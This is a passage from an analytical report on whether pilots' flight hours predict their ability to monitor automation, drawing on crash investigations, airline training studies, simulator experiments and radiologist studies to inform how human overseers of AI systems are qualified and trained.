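When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, he did not work out what was happening either. The airplane's design made the problem harder to diagnose. Once the measured speed became very low, the warning system treated the readings as invalid and stopped sounding, so when the pilot at times correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The airplane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard. The French investigators' 2012 final report found that neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had thousands of hours in cruise, almost all with the autopilot on.

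The pilots of Asiana 214 thought the automation was still controlling their speed after it had stopped, whereas the Air France crew had control handed to them suddenly. The Asiana flight, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco in clear weather on July 6, 2013. The pilot flying had more than 9,600 hours but fewer than 50 on the 777, and was training as a captain on it. His instructor sat beside him with over 12,000 hours, including about 3,200 on the 777. The airplane was too high, and the trainee selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. That combination stops the automatic throttle from controlling speed, but he believed the automatic throttle would keep the airplane from getting too slow.

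Asiana Flight 214 had a target approach speed of 137 knots but slowed to about 103 before the crew tried, too late, to climb away. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died. The NTSB blamed the crew's poor monitoring and their reliance on systems they did not fully understand, and criticised how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained the automatic throttle. As in the Buffalo crash, two pilots let their speed fall too far, though the Asiana crew had about four times as many combined flight hours.

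These two crashes show that thousands of hours of experience do not guarantee that a pilot will notice or understand a failure of automation. They also suggest two reasons. Pilots get little practice at handling failures when a system usually works, and they can have a mistaken idea of how a mode behaves for years if nothing exposes it. But the crashes cannot show that experience is useless. Experienced crews fly most of the world's airliners, so they would have most of the crashes even if experience made each flight much safer. The two crashes are also not a random sample, since writers on automation return to them because the crews were experienced and the mistakes were startling.

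Supporters of the hours rule can point to Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in January 2009, four weeks before the Colgan crash, after birds had disabled both engines. Everyone survived. Sullenberger had nearly 20,000 flight hours and later campaigned for the rule. But his landing, like the Asiana crash, is a single case and therefore weak evidence about whether more hours make pilots safer.

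In several accidents, a pilot had little experience with the particular airplane. The Asiana trainee was new to the 777. The Colgan captain had 3,379 hours but, as Boss and colleagues note, only 111 on the Q400. The captain of the PenAir flight at Unalaska had about 20,000 hours but only about 100 on that model, and the NTSB faulted the airline for letting him fly into such a difficult airport. This pattern would suggest asking how long an AI overseer has worked with the specific system rather than how long they have been in the profession. But Sullenberger's first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, had more than 15,000 hours and only 37 on the Airbus, and he performed well. To test the idea, researchers would need to know how many pilots who are new to an airplane land it safely every day.

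## What airline training records show about flight hours

Crashes are rare, but every new first officer must pass the airline's training course, and each year some struggle or drop out. Researchers can therefore compare the training results of thousands of pilots who started with different amounts of experience. The largest project of this kind is the Pilot Source Study, which Guy Smith of Embry-Riddle and colleagues from several other universities carried out in four waves between 2010 and 2018.

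At each regional airline, the researchers copied pilots' flight hours, education and earlier jobs from the hiring files, matched them with the training files and removed the names. A new first officer typically goes through ground school and simulator sessions, then flies with passengers under an instructor captain's supervision, usually for at least 25 hours. The studies mainly measure success by whether the pilot completed this training and how many extra training events (repeated or added lessons and checks) the pilot needed.

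### Four waves with different answers

| Wave | Pilots | Airlines | When hired | Flight hours of the most successful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,156 | 6 | 2005–2009 | 501–1,000 |
| 2012 | 4,024 | 7 | 2005–2011 | 1,001–1,500 |
| 2015 | 6,734 | 19 | 2013–2015 | 1,500 or fewer |
| 2018 | 9,776 | 5 | 2015–2018 | 750–999 |

In the first wave, *Pilot Source Study* (Smith, NewMyer and colleagues, 2010) found that 96.5% of pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours completed the course, compared with 92.1% of those with more than 1,500. The two groups averaged 0.85 and 1.12 extra training events, a small difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. The paper's own effect size for hours, across all four groups, is only 0.079.

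Pilots with 501 to 1,000 flight hours were the most successful group in 2010, but in 2012 they needed more extra training than others, and pilots with 1,001 to 1,500 hours did best. Smith, Herchko and colleagues (2013) called their results on total hours inconclusive in *The 2012 Pilot Source Study (Phase III)*. The two studies covered mostly the same hiring years, so if there were an ideal number of hours, it should have been about the same in both.

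The 2015 wave covered nearly every pilot the regional airlines hired in the rule's first two years. Counts in *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2016) imply that about 7% of pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer did not complete the course, compared with 25% of those with more than 4,500. The gap was narrower for extra training, which about 33% of the low-hours group needed, compared with 41% of everyone else. *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern at the five regional airlines that had hired the most pilots. Completion was 95.7% for pilots with 750 to 999 hours, 94.0% for those with 1,000 to 1,500, and 89% overall.

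Even so, flight hours are a poor guide to how an individual pilot will do. The papers' statistics imply that hours accounted for 0.8% of the variation between pilots in completion in 2010, 3.0% in 2015 and 2.0% in 2018. For extra training, they accounted for 0.5% to 2.2%. Smith, Bjerke and colleagues (2017) told a Senate subcommittee in *2015 Pilot Source Study* that flight hours are "not a reliable predictor of performance by pilots". The figures support that conclusion, but it is much weaker than saying that extra hours make pilots worse.

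### Pilots hired before and after the rule

*Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) combined the 2010 and 2012 samples and compared them with the pilots hired under the rule. Average flight hours nearly doubled, from 1,597 to 3,071, but the share of pilots who completed training fell from 93.4% to 83.6%. The share who needed extra training rose from about 25% to 38%.

The rise in extra training is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2010 sample, 39% of pilots needed extra training, about the same as in 2015. The combined figure for 2010 and 2012 is lower because the share in the 2012 sample works out at about 17%. Both samples predate the rule, so differences between airlines in training and record-keeping can apparently more than double the share without any change in the law. Completion rates were steadier, at about 94% and 93% in those samples, so their later fall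 is harder to dismiss.

The 2017 paper also reports a positive correlation (0.256) between flight hours and extra training. But this analysis combines pilots from before and after the rule, and both quantities rose after 2013, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. Before the rule, pilots who needed extra training averaged fewer hours than those who did not (1,439 against 1,647). After the rule, they averaged slightly more (3,103 against 2,896).

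*The Impact of the First Officer Qualification Ruling* (Shane, 2015) avoids mixing different airlines by studying only one. It compares 232 pilots whom a regional airline hired between 2005 and 2008 with 184 whom it hired in the rule's first 16 months. The totals vary because some of the later group were still in training.

| | Hired 2005–2008 | Hired 2013–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight hours | 1,654 | 3,095 |
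| Completed the course | 223 of 232 (96%) | 140 of 155 (90%) |
| Needed extra training | 21 of 232 (9%) | 56 of 172 (33%) |
| Needed extra training, among pilots with 1,500 hours or more | 8 of 103 (8%) | 53 of 151 (35%) |
| Needed extra training, among pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours | 13 of 129 (10%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |

The effect size is 0.296 for extra training, close to the usual benchmark of 0.3 for a medium effect, and 0.122 for completion, which is small. But the breakdown by hours suggests that the extra experience did not cause the worse results. Among pilots with at least 1,500 hours, the later group needed extra training more than four times as often as the earlier one. Before the rule, having 1,500 hours made almost no difference at this airline. Something else must have changed, such as the applicants, the course or the way instructors recorded problems.

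Shane suggests that regional airlines may have ended up with weaker recruits because the pool of applicants was shrinking. If the rule itself shrank the pool, it could have lowered the standard of new first officers even though the extra flying harmed none of them. A study of hours alone would miss this effect, which matters just as much when deciding whether to impose such a requirement.

### Which backgrounds predicted success

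Time since college graduation predicted course completion better than flight hours did. In 2015 it accounted for 6.7% of the variation, more than twice as much as flight hours. In 2018, 94.6% of pilots who had graduated within the previous five years completed the course, compared with 72.0% of those who graduated 26 to 30 years earlier. Age, which the researchers first analysed in that wave, was about as strong a predictor.

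Structured college training also helped in most waves. In 2010, graduates of flight degrees accredited by the Aviation Accreditation Board International averaged 0.64 extra training events, compared with 1.08 for other pilots. This difference of 0.31 standard deviations was the largest that the first wave found for extra training. Pilots with an instructor's certificate also needed less extra training, by about 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers told the Senate that the 2012 results matched those of 2010 in everything but hours, but their later summary reported that neither the degree nor the certificate had a significant effect on extra training in 2012. In 2018, graduates of accredited programmes again did better on both measures.

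Former military pilots needed less extra training in 2015 and 2018 but were no more likely than others to complete the course. Earlier failed tests, like those in the Colgan captain's record, were a weak predictor of how pilots did in training. In 2018, pilots who reported two or more failures needed more extra training, and supervised flying took longer with each additional failure. But failures accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in supervised flying, and about 90% of pilots completed the course whether they reported none, one or two. The link may be stronger, because pilots reported their own failures and some may have left them out, as the Colgan captain did.

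There is also some direct evidence on recent flying. In 2018, pilots who had flown more than about 500 hours in the previous six months had a significantly higher completion rate (91.3%) than pilots who had flown less. Only 17% of the records included recent flight hours, though, and some entries looked wrong. Smith and colleagues also cite a later study by Shane, again at one airline, in which pilots did better if they had flown recently and had been in a structured training environment.

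Together, the results suggest that the kind of experience pilots have and how recent it is matter more in an airline's training course than their total flight hours. The 1,500-hour rule lengthens the gap between flight school and the airline for many pilots, so their training is less recent when they start the course. However, recent graduates may do well in the airline's course simply because they are used to structured training.

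### Why pilots with many hours might do worse

The rule distorts the comparison in the last two waves. Since 2013, pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours have needed a restricted certificate, which requires military training or an aviation degree. About two-thirds of the low-hours pilots in the 2015 analysis of completion held one, so comparing them with pilots who had more hours partly compares structured with unstructured training. The 2010 and 2012 waves don't have this problem, but a different hours group did best in each.

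Time since graduation may explain much of the rest. The researchers analysed the 2015 data with a program that repeatedly splits pilots into groups by whichever background factor best predicts completion, after having it separate them by type of degree first. For every group of graduates, the best remaining predictor was time since graduation, and after that split, flight hours did not significantly improve the prediction. Among graduates of accredited programmes, completion was 97% for those who had graduated in the previous four years and 73% for those who had graduated more than ten years earlier. The paper gives lower probabilities because it multiplies these rates by the overall completion rate of 84%, and so counts the same dropouts twice.

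A pilot with 5,000 hours who starts as a first officer at a regional airline is also unusual. Major airlines compete for experienced pilots, so those who apply to a regional airline may be people the majors turned down or people returning after years away from flying. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Bjerke, Smith and colleagues, 2016) found that pilots hired after the rule showed signs of career switching, had less aviation education and were more often former military pilots.

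Hiring decisions can hide the benefit of experience in training records, even when the applicants are typical. Suppose an airline hires pilots with 600 hours only if they seem very able, but may accept less able pilots with 4,000. Among the pilots it hires, those with fewer hours will tend to be more able, and they may do better in training even if experience helps everyone.

Some of the pilots who did not complete the course could have done so. In 2018, the airlines recorded half of the 926 departures as due to poor performance and 28.5% as resignations, although some pilots resigned to avoid dismissal. Pilots with many hours may have had better offers elsewhere, which would help explain why, in 2015, hours were less strongly linked to extra training than to completion. Better offers probably don't explain all the dropouts, since one training manager estimated that 15% to 18% of new pilots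 left because they were not progressing enough.

The records are rough. Pilots reported their own hours, sometimes months or years before the airline hired them, and some airlines deleted failed scores or corrected them to 100%. In 2010 and 2012 the researchers sampled whichever airlines were willing and able to take part. The 2015 sample is stronger because it included almost all the regional airlines.

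### Sponsors, critics and replies

AABI and the University Aviation Association commissioned the first wave in February 2010, after the FAA asked whether graduates of accredited programmes were better prepared. AABI therefore had a stake in the answer, and most of the researchers worked at universities that teach aviation. They described the study as unsponsored and unfunded, to protect it from accusations of bias. Two universities, five major airlines, an association and a consulting firm paid for the 2015 wave. Its organisers refused money from AABI and the regional airlines. The 2018 sponsors included AABI's research committee, the Regional Airline Association and two of the airlines in the study.

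These interests are a reason to be careful with the recommendations, though they do not make the counts wrong. In 2017 the researchers proposed letting graduates of accredited programmes qualify with 750 hours, as military pilots do, which would make those degrees more valuable. *New Independent Population Study by Aviation Accreditation Board International*, an announcement published by AviationPros, called the 2015 results "firm evidence" that expanding the restricted certificate would advance safety. Regional airlines also used this argument in lobbying.

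Several reviewers objected that the researchers had collected the 2015 data too soon after the rule took effect. The researchers responded with the 2018 wave, in which pilots with fewer hours again did better in training. But the reviewers may have been partly right about the fall in completion, since the completion rate had recovered from 84% to 89% by 2018. The 2018 paper does not show this recovery because it lists the 2015 dropout rate as 11%, when the earlier counts give 16%. The improvement could also reflect the choice of airlines, and the share of pilots who needed extra training rose from 38% to 45%.

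The researchers and the pilots' union agree more about training than the dispute over hours suggests. In March, the union supported both a higher minimum number of hours and a restricted certificate that gave credit for good training (ALPA, 2012). Smith told the Regional Airline Association that he was not advocating any particular number of hours, and that what mattered was how pilots spent the time between flight school and the airline.

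### What passing the course measures

Experience looks more useful once pilots leave the simulator. In 2015, pilots who needed an unusually long period of supervised flying had averaged 1,079 hours in multi-engine airplanes, compared with 1,584 for the others, and had less turbine experience. Their total hours were only slightly lower, at 2,696 against 2,914. Pilots who needed extra help in later refresher training also had fewer total hours. Former flight instructors were more likely than expected to complete the course, but also more likely to need a long period of supervised flying.

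Smith and colleagues suggest that experience may help more at this stage because the pilot is in a real airplane. If so, studies that focus on earlier stages will underestimate the value of experience. But the effects are small, and the 2018 wave showed no link between total hours and unusually long supervised flying.

The researchers acknowledge that none of their studies collected safety data. They assume that performance in training is related to safety, which is reasonable for basic competence but uncertain for monitoring. The training files record whether a pilot had to repeat a lesson or check, but not how many errors a new first officer caught, missed or wrongly reported while monitoring the automation and the other pilot. They therefore cannot show whether experience improves monitoring, the part of the job most like overseeing an AI system.

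## What simulator tests and cockpit observation show about experienced pilots

To measure how well pilots monitor, researchers have to sit behind them on real flights or put them in a simulator and make something go wrong. Both methods have drawbacks, but they measure the skill an overseer needs much more directly than training files do.

### Ordinary flights

Todd and Thomas (2012) used records from 287 short-haul jet flights at an Australian airline in *Flight hours and flight crew performance in commercial aviation*. Over six weeks, trained observers had ridden in the cockpit and taken notes from preparation to parking. Todd and Thomas split the pilots into low-hour and high-hour groups, at 1,500 flight hours for first officers and 5,000 for captains, because airlines often use those figures for hiring and promotion. About 17% of the first officers and 15% of the captains were in the low-hour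 groups.

Observers assessed technical performance by whether the pilot flying had the approach under control. They checked six things, including speed, rate of descent, thrust and flight path, at 1,000 feet above the airfield and again at 500 feet. *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012) reports no significant difference between the experience groups. The groups also dealt about equally well with the 845 threats, such as bad weather, and 811 crew errors that the observers recorded.

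However, the study could easily have missed a real difference. If first officers flew half of the approaches, those with low hours flew only about 24. Suppose they failed a check on 10% of approaches and their experienced colleagues on 5%. The low-hour group would then have had two or three failures instead of the one or two expected at the experienced pilots' rate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

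The observers scored each crew as a whole on 16 non-technical items, from 1 to 4. Crews that paired an experienced captain with a low-hour first officer scored lower on monitoring and cross-checking. Todd and Thomas suggest that the newer first officers may not have known the operation well enough to check it, or that the captains may have been too busy managing them. The difference may also be a coincidence, since testing 16 items at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one such result by chance. The only other difference was that crews of two low-hour pilots scored lower on cooperation.

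The clearest difference was in the use of automation. Low-hour first officers kept the autopilot on until 655 feet on average, while the more experienced ones disconnected it at 1,168 feet. At a typical rate of descent, the experienced group flew by hand for about 45 seconds longer on each approach. The newer pilots may have been depending on the autopilot, or sensibly using it to free their attention for other tasks. The experienced ones may have wanted the practice before becoming captains.

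The observers saw only normal operations, and crews may have given the harder flights to the more experienced pilot, which would make less experienced pilots look better. Todd and Thomas therefore recommended studying abnormal events in a simulator.

### Simulator checks at three airlines

Todd and Thomas did this themselves a year later in *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (2013), a study for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. They collected grades from simulator checks, which included emergencies such as engine failures, and from checks on ordinary flights. Airline examiners, called check captains, had graded each skill from 1 to 5. Every pilot passed the simulator check, so the researchers compared how many scored a 4 or a 5, the grades above the required standard.

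| | Pilots below / above 1,500 hours | Exceeded the standard on situation awareness | Exceeded the standard on leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 69 / 404 | 74% / 88% | Not graded in the simulator |
| Airline B | 19 / 150 | 26% / 68% | 11% / 66% |
| Airline C | 26 / 141 | 36% / 75% | 39% / 75% |

Airline A's pilots were second officers, who relieve the others during cruise, and the rest were first officers.

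The bureau concluded that there was no evidence that low-hour pilots were any less competent, which is more favorable to them than the results justify. Low-hour pilots scored worse at all three airlines on situation awareness, which means knowing what the airplane and its surroundings are doing and what is likely to happen next. This is close to what an overseer does. At Airline B, 4 of the 19 low-hour pilots had to repeat a landing with a failed engine, compared with 5 of the 150 others. At Airline A, 81% of low-hour pilots and 91% of the rest exceeded the standard for monitoring duties, though this difference was not significant by the researchers' strict threshold.

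The grades may exaggerate the gap because check captains knew whom they were grading, even though they did not know what the study was testing. Todd and Thomas warn that an examiner may give a newcomer a 3 for a performance that would earn an experienced pilot a 4, and they saw signs of this at Airline B. But an examiner with that habit should mark newcomers down on nearly everything. At Airline C, only two of the 15 items, situation awareness and leadership, differed clearly, so some of the gap is probably real.

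The study also compared cadets, whom an airline trains almost from scratch, with "direct entry" pilots, who had flown elsewhere first. Airline B's cadets had joined with about 280 flight hours. When the researchers looked at their checks five years later, the cadets had nearly 4,000 hours and the direct entry pilots had about 11,000. By then the two groups no longer differed significantly on situation awareness. The cadets were weaker only on crew resource management, which covers communication and sharing out work, and that result was borderline. On ordinary flights, more cadets than direct entry pilots exceeded the standard for communication (95.5% against 84.9%), although the study's discussion mistakenly treats this as a weakness.

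This suggests that pilots gain much of the benefit in their first few thousand hours, and can do so at an airline. The American rule requires them to fly most of the first 1,500 hours somewhere else. That experience may help too. At Airline A, most direct entry pilots came from small aircraft and similar flying, and more of them than of the cadets exceeded the standard on situation awareness. But the direct entry pilots had joined with about 3,800 hours on average and the cadets with about 250, so we can learn little from the comparison about the effect of raising a threshold from 250 hours to 1,500.

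### When the automation is wrong

Flight examiners mostly test pilots on failures of the airplane, but in the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested pilots on failures of the automation. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the automation did not report, from commission errors, in which a person follows the automation's wrong advice without checking it. Both lower an overseer's detection rate because the automation's error goes uncaught.

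In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without alerting them. The pilots missed roughly half of these failures. Later, the display showed an engine fire message while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. All the pilots who received this message shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Many also recalled confirming signs that had never appeared.

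The more experienced pilots in the study tended to show more automation bias. In another experiment, Victor Riley (1994) found that experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on an automated system after it had failed. Neither result proves that experience causes overreliance, since the samples were small and the pilots differed in other ways. But experience could plausibly have this effect, because someone who has watched a system work correctly for ten thousand hours has good reason to trust it and has seldom gained anything by checking.

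The researchers also tried to make pilots feel accountable. They told one group that they would monitor its use of the automation and ask each pilot to justify it afterwards. They told the other group that the recording computer had broken, and pointed the camera away. The two groups performed about the same. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more and missed less, but that may reflect the kind of people they were. Students, by contrast, had made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them responsible for accuracy or overall performance. Professional pilots may already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them feel.

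Adding a second person did not reduce errors in a simplified flight task that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In the test, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always right, yet on average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The test may understate what a good partner could add, because the "co-pilot" was also solving multiplication problems. Still, a parallel study of professional crews at NASA found that automation bias persisted with two pilots, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

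Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, rather than that they could, made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events. A wrong instruction gives a person something to check, but they can catch an unannounced event only by looking at the instruments unprompted.

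In another of Skitka's studies, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events and students without it to about 84, so these experiments did not show that people would be better off without automation. But students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 0.18 of the same events. An overseer can therefore improve the overall result and still be poor at catching the machine's errors.

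Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Pilots often looked at the display of the autopilot's mode without realising that the mode was wrong for the situation. The researchers attributed these failures to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the system. More vigilance would not have helped a pilot who did not know what the display should have shown. This is a reason to train people on how a system works as well as how to operate it.

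### Which skills fade

A pilot who notices an error must also be able to take over. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without practice. Their instrument scanning and handling of the controls had held up well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing their position and doing mental arithmetic. US rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

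Airline pilots let computers do much of their flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, about twelve times the threshold in the American rule. Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off. Only two also turned off the flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

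The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. When they flew an arrival with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, by an average of 732 feet. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. An error that large suggests that a pilot has lost track of the plan, because clumsy flying alone would not cause it. Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after disabling the system that announces such failures. The pilots also had more trouble recognising these failures than flying by hand.

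One result recalls the crash of Asiana 214, whose pilot misunderstood when the automatic throttle would control his speed. When Casner's pilots had to abandon a landing while flying by hand, they did worse with partial automation than with none. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets with the automatic throttle and flight director on, and 2 with both off. The researchers thought the pace of the manoeuvre might have overwhelmed the pilots, and had earlier wondered whether pilots understood how the throttle behaves without the autopilot.

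About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were on something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when flying by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks, but mind wandering was not related to accuracy in hand-flying. This fits the idea that pilots stay mentally sharp by following the computer's work closely. But the study was small, and sharper pilots may find it easier to stay attentive.

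Other researchers have found a greater decline in manual skill. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots hand-fly an instrument approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flight hours, hours on the same type of aircraft or time since flight school. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) also linked recent hand-flying to how well airline pilots handled the controls.

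Casner and colleagues found no significant link between motor skill and recent practice, but they counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far each pilot drifted from the ideal path. Motor skill probably erodes a little without practice, but usually not enough to take the airplane outside safe limits. Casner's results suggest that lack of practice would impair an AI overseer who has to keep track of a situation more than one who relies on motor skill.

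A qualification rule that requires recent practice would need to name the skill. The pilots in Casner's study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so they would have satisfied almost any general test of recent work, but they were out of practice only at the tasks the computers normally did for them.

### Announced and unannounced emergencies

The captain of the Buffalo flight had passed stall training in which he knew the stall was coming. Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether such advance knowledge matters in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that every airline trains for: a stall, an engine failure on take-off and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind near the ground). Each pilot faced each emergency twice, once in the familiar form used in training and once unexpectedly.

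The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when the events came in their familiar form. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The researchers concluded that routine training lets pilots memorise a response to an exercise without practising how to recognise the problem and choose what to do. A pilot could therefore have a perfect record after two years of identical checks but be only modestly protected against unexpected events.

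Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) found a similar weakness even straight after practice. They trained 20 airline pilots to recover from a stall in a simulator, then tested them on one expected stall and one unexpected one. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure in the unexpected stall. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because they had just practised the procedure.

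There is some evidence that better training can narrow this gap. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues taught 20 pilots to handle control problems in an unfamiliar airplane. Ten practised in a predictable order, while the other ten practised the same responses in varied situations without knowing what would come next. The second group did better in a later surprise test. The trial was small and tested the pilots soon after training, so it cannot show how long the advantage lasts or whether it extends to very different failures.

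Airlines had until March 2019 to begin the stall and upset training required by the FAA's 2013 rule, and European rules now include training for surprise and startle. But a "surprise" exercise is a much weaker test of whether pilots can recognize a stall if they all know that this year's session includes one.

### Training to a standard

The main alternative to counting hours is competency-based training, in which instructors define what a pilot must be able to do and train the pilot until they can do it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, introduced the multi-crew pilot licence in 2006, which applies this approach to beginners. A trainee learns basic flying in a light aircraft, then works with a partner in increasingly realistic simulators, alternating between flying and monitoring. Instructors assess the trainee throughout, including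 on how the crew anticipates threats and catches its own errors. The course normally ends with at least 12 take-offs and landings in a real airliner.

The licence's 240 hours are still an input requirement, but they can include time as the monitoring pilot, which makes them more relevant to oversight than solo hours in a light aircraft. A trainee can also practise a dozen failures in an afternoon that an instructor in Arizona might never see. But trainees get less exposure to real weather and air traffic, and to the consequences of their own decisions.

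None of the pilots in Todd and Thomas's 2013 study had trained for this licence, though people sometimes cite the results in its favour. All of them, including the cadets, held at least an ordinary commercial licence. The results support the broader idea that an airline can take a pilot with a few hundred hours and train them to an acceptable standard. They also suggest that such pilots need extra work on situation awareness and leadership, which a competency-based course could provide.

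Evidence-based training applies the same approach to working airline pilots. Traditionally, these pilots return to the simulator every six months or so and repeat a list of manoeuvres that hardly changes. The 2013 international manual on evidence-based training replaced the list with topics chosen from accident reports, flight data and observations of ordinary flights. A session begins with a realistic flight in which something goes wrong, and the instructor grades the crew on competencies such as communication, problem solving and managing the automation. The pilots then practise specific manoeuvres and spend the remaining time on scenarios that address their weaknesses.

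The design addresses several of the problems in the experiments. Varied scenarios make the test harder to memorise, and instructors grade recognition and judgement as well as handling. The separate phase for manoeuvres is also important because *Manual flying skills under the influence of performance shaping factors* notes that airlines' scenario training frequently neglects basic flying skills.

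The experimental evidence is better for one ingredient, unpredictable practice, than for either programme as a whole. An airline that adopts evidence-based training can compare pilots' grades before and after, but it has changed the test along with the training. The grades also depend on instructors' judgement, so the bias that Todd and Thomas suspected could affect them. To find out whether the programme improves monitoring, an airline would need to give pilots from both systems the same unannounced failures and have their responses graded by someone who doesn't know which system trained each pilot.

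### Rare failures

In a simulator, every pilot faces the same failure, so researchers know how many had the chance to catch it and how many did. Accident records don't show this. Researchers can also test failures too dangerous to create in the air, and repeat them with pilots of different experience. But few of these experiments covered the range of experience that matters for the hours rule. Casner's 2014 study included no beginners, and Skitka's tested students without comparing them to professionals.

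Small samples can reveal a large weakness but cannot rule out a smaller one. If all 18 pilots in an experiment handle a failure correctly, the true rate of pilot error could still be as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level, which would alarm an airline. At that rate, 18 pilots in a row would succeed about one time in twenty (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05). Lowering the upper limit to 1% would require about 300 pilots, with no errors among them.

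The harder problem is that failures in a simulator are never truly rare. The automated aid in Skitka's study made 12 mistakes in 100 events, in little more than an hour. An airline pilot may fly for years without a serious automation failure, and has no experimenter present to hint that one may occur. People generally monitor a reliable system less closely, so simulator studies probably overstate how many failures pilots would catch at work. On the other hand, students with nothing at stake may take less care than professionals carrying passengers. Yet Mosier's professional pilots missed about half of the silent failures, even though they knew they were in a study.

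Todd and Thomas proposed studying approaches on a larger scale with the data that airlines already record on every flight. Those records would cover far more flights than an observer could ride on, without an observer's presence making the pilots more careful. They would show how soon a crew corrected a falling speed, for example, but not whether the pilot monitoring had noticed it first.

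## What experiments show about experts who check AI output

Most experiments on experts who check AI output come from medicine, where software marks suspicious spots on scans and, more recently, suggests diagnoses in ordinary language. This is because a doctor can review dozens of scans in an afternoon, so researchers can plant many wrong answers among the software's correct ones and count how many the doctor catches. Simulator studies of pilots rarely include more than a few failures per person.

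### Experience and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers chose a suggested rating to show with each mammogram, and the radiologists believed these suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

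| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to reach the right rating despite wrong advice, though they failed more than half the time. All three groups departed from correct suggestions about equally often (20%, 19% and 18%), so the very experienced group did not do better by being more suspicious in general. If we count only a correct rating as catching an error, d′ is about 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the middle group and 0.8 for the very experienced group. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because a radiologist can reject a wrong rating and then choose another wrong one.

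No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions or just better at reading mammograms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI, adds that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's health depended on the answers. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what happens in a hospital, but the comparison between groups is good evidence that experience helps.

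Experience helped even more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually suggestible person could have changed the result.

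Experienced readers may be more vulnerable when the AI misses something, because there is no mark on the screen to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On cases where the AI had missed the cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is another small study, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the participants were professional screeners.

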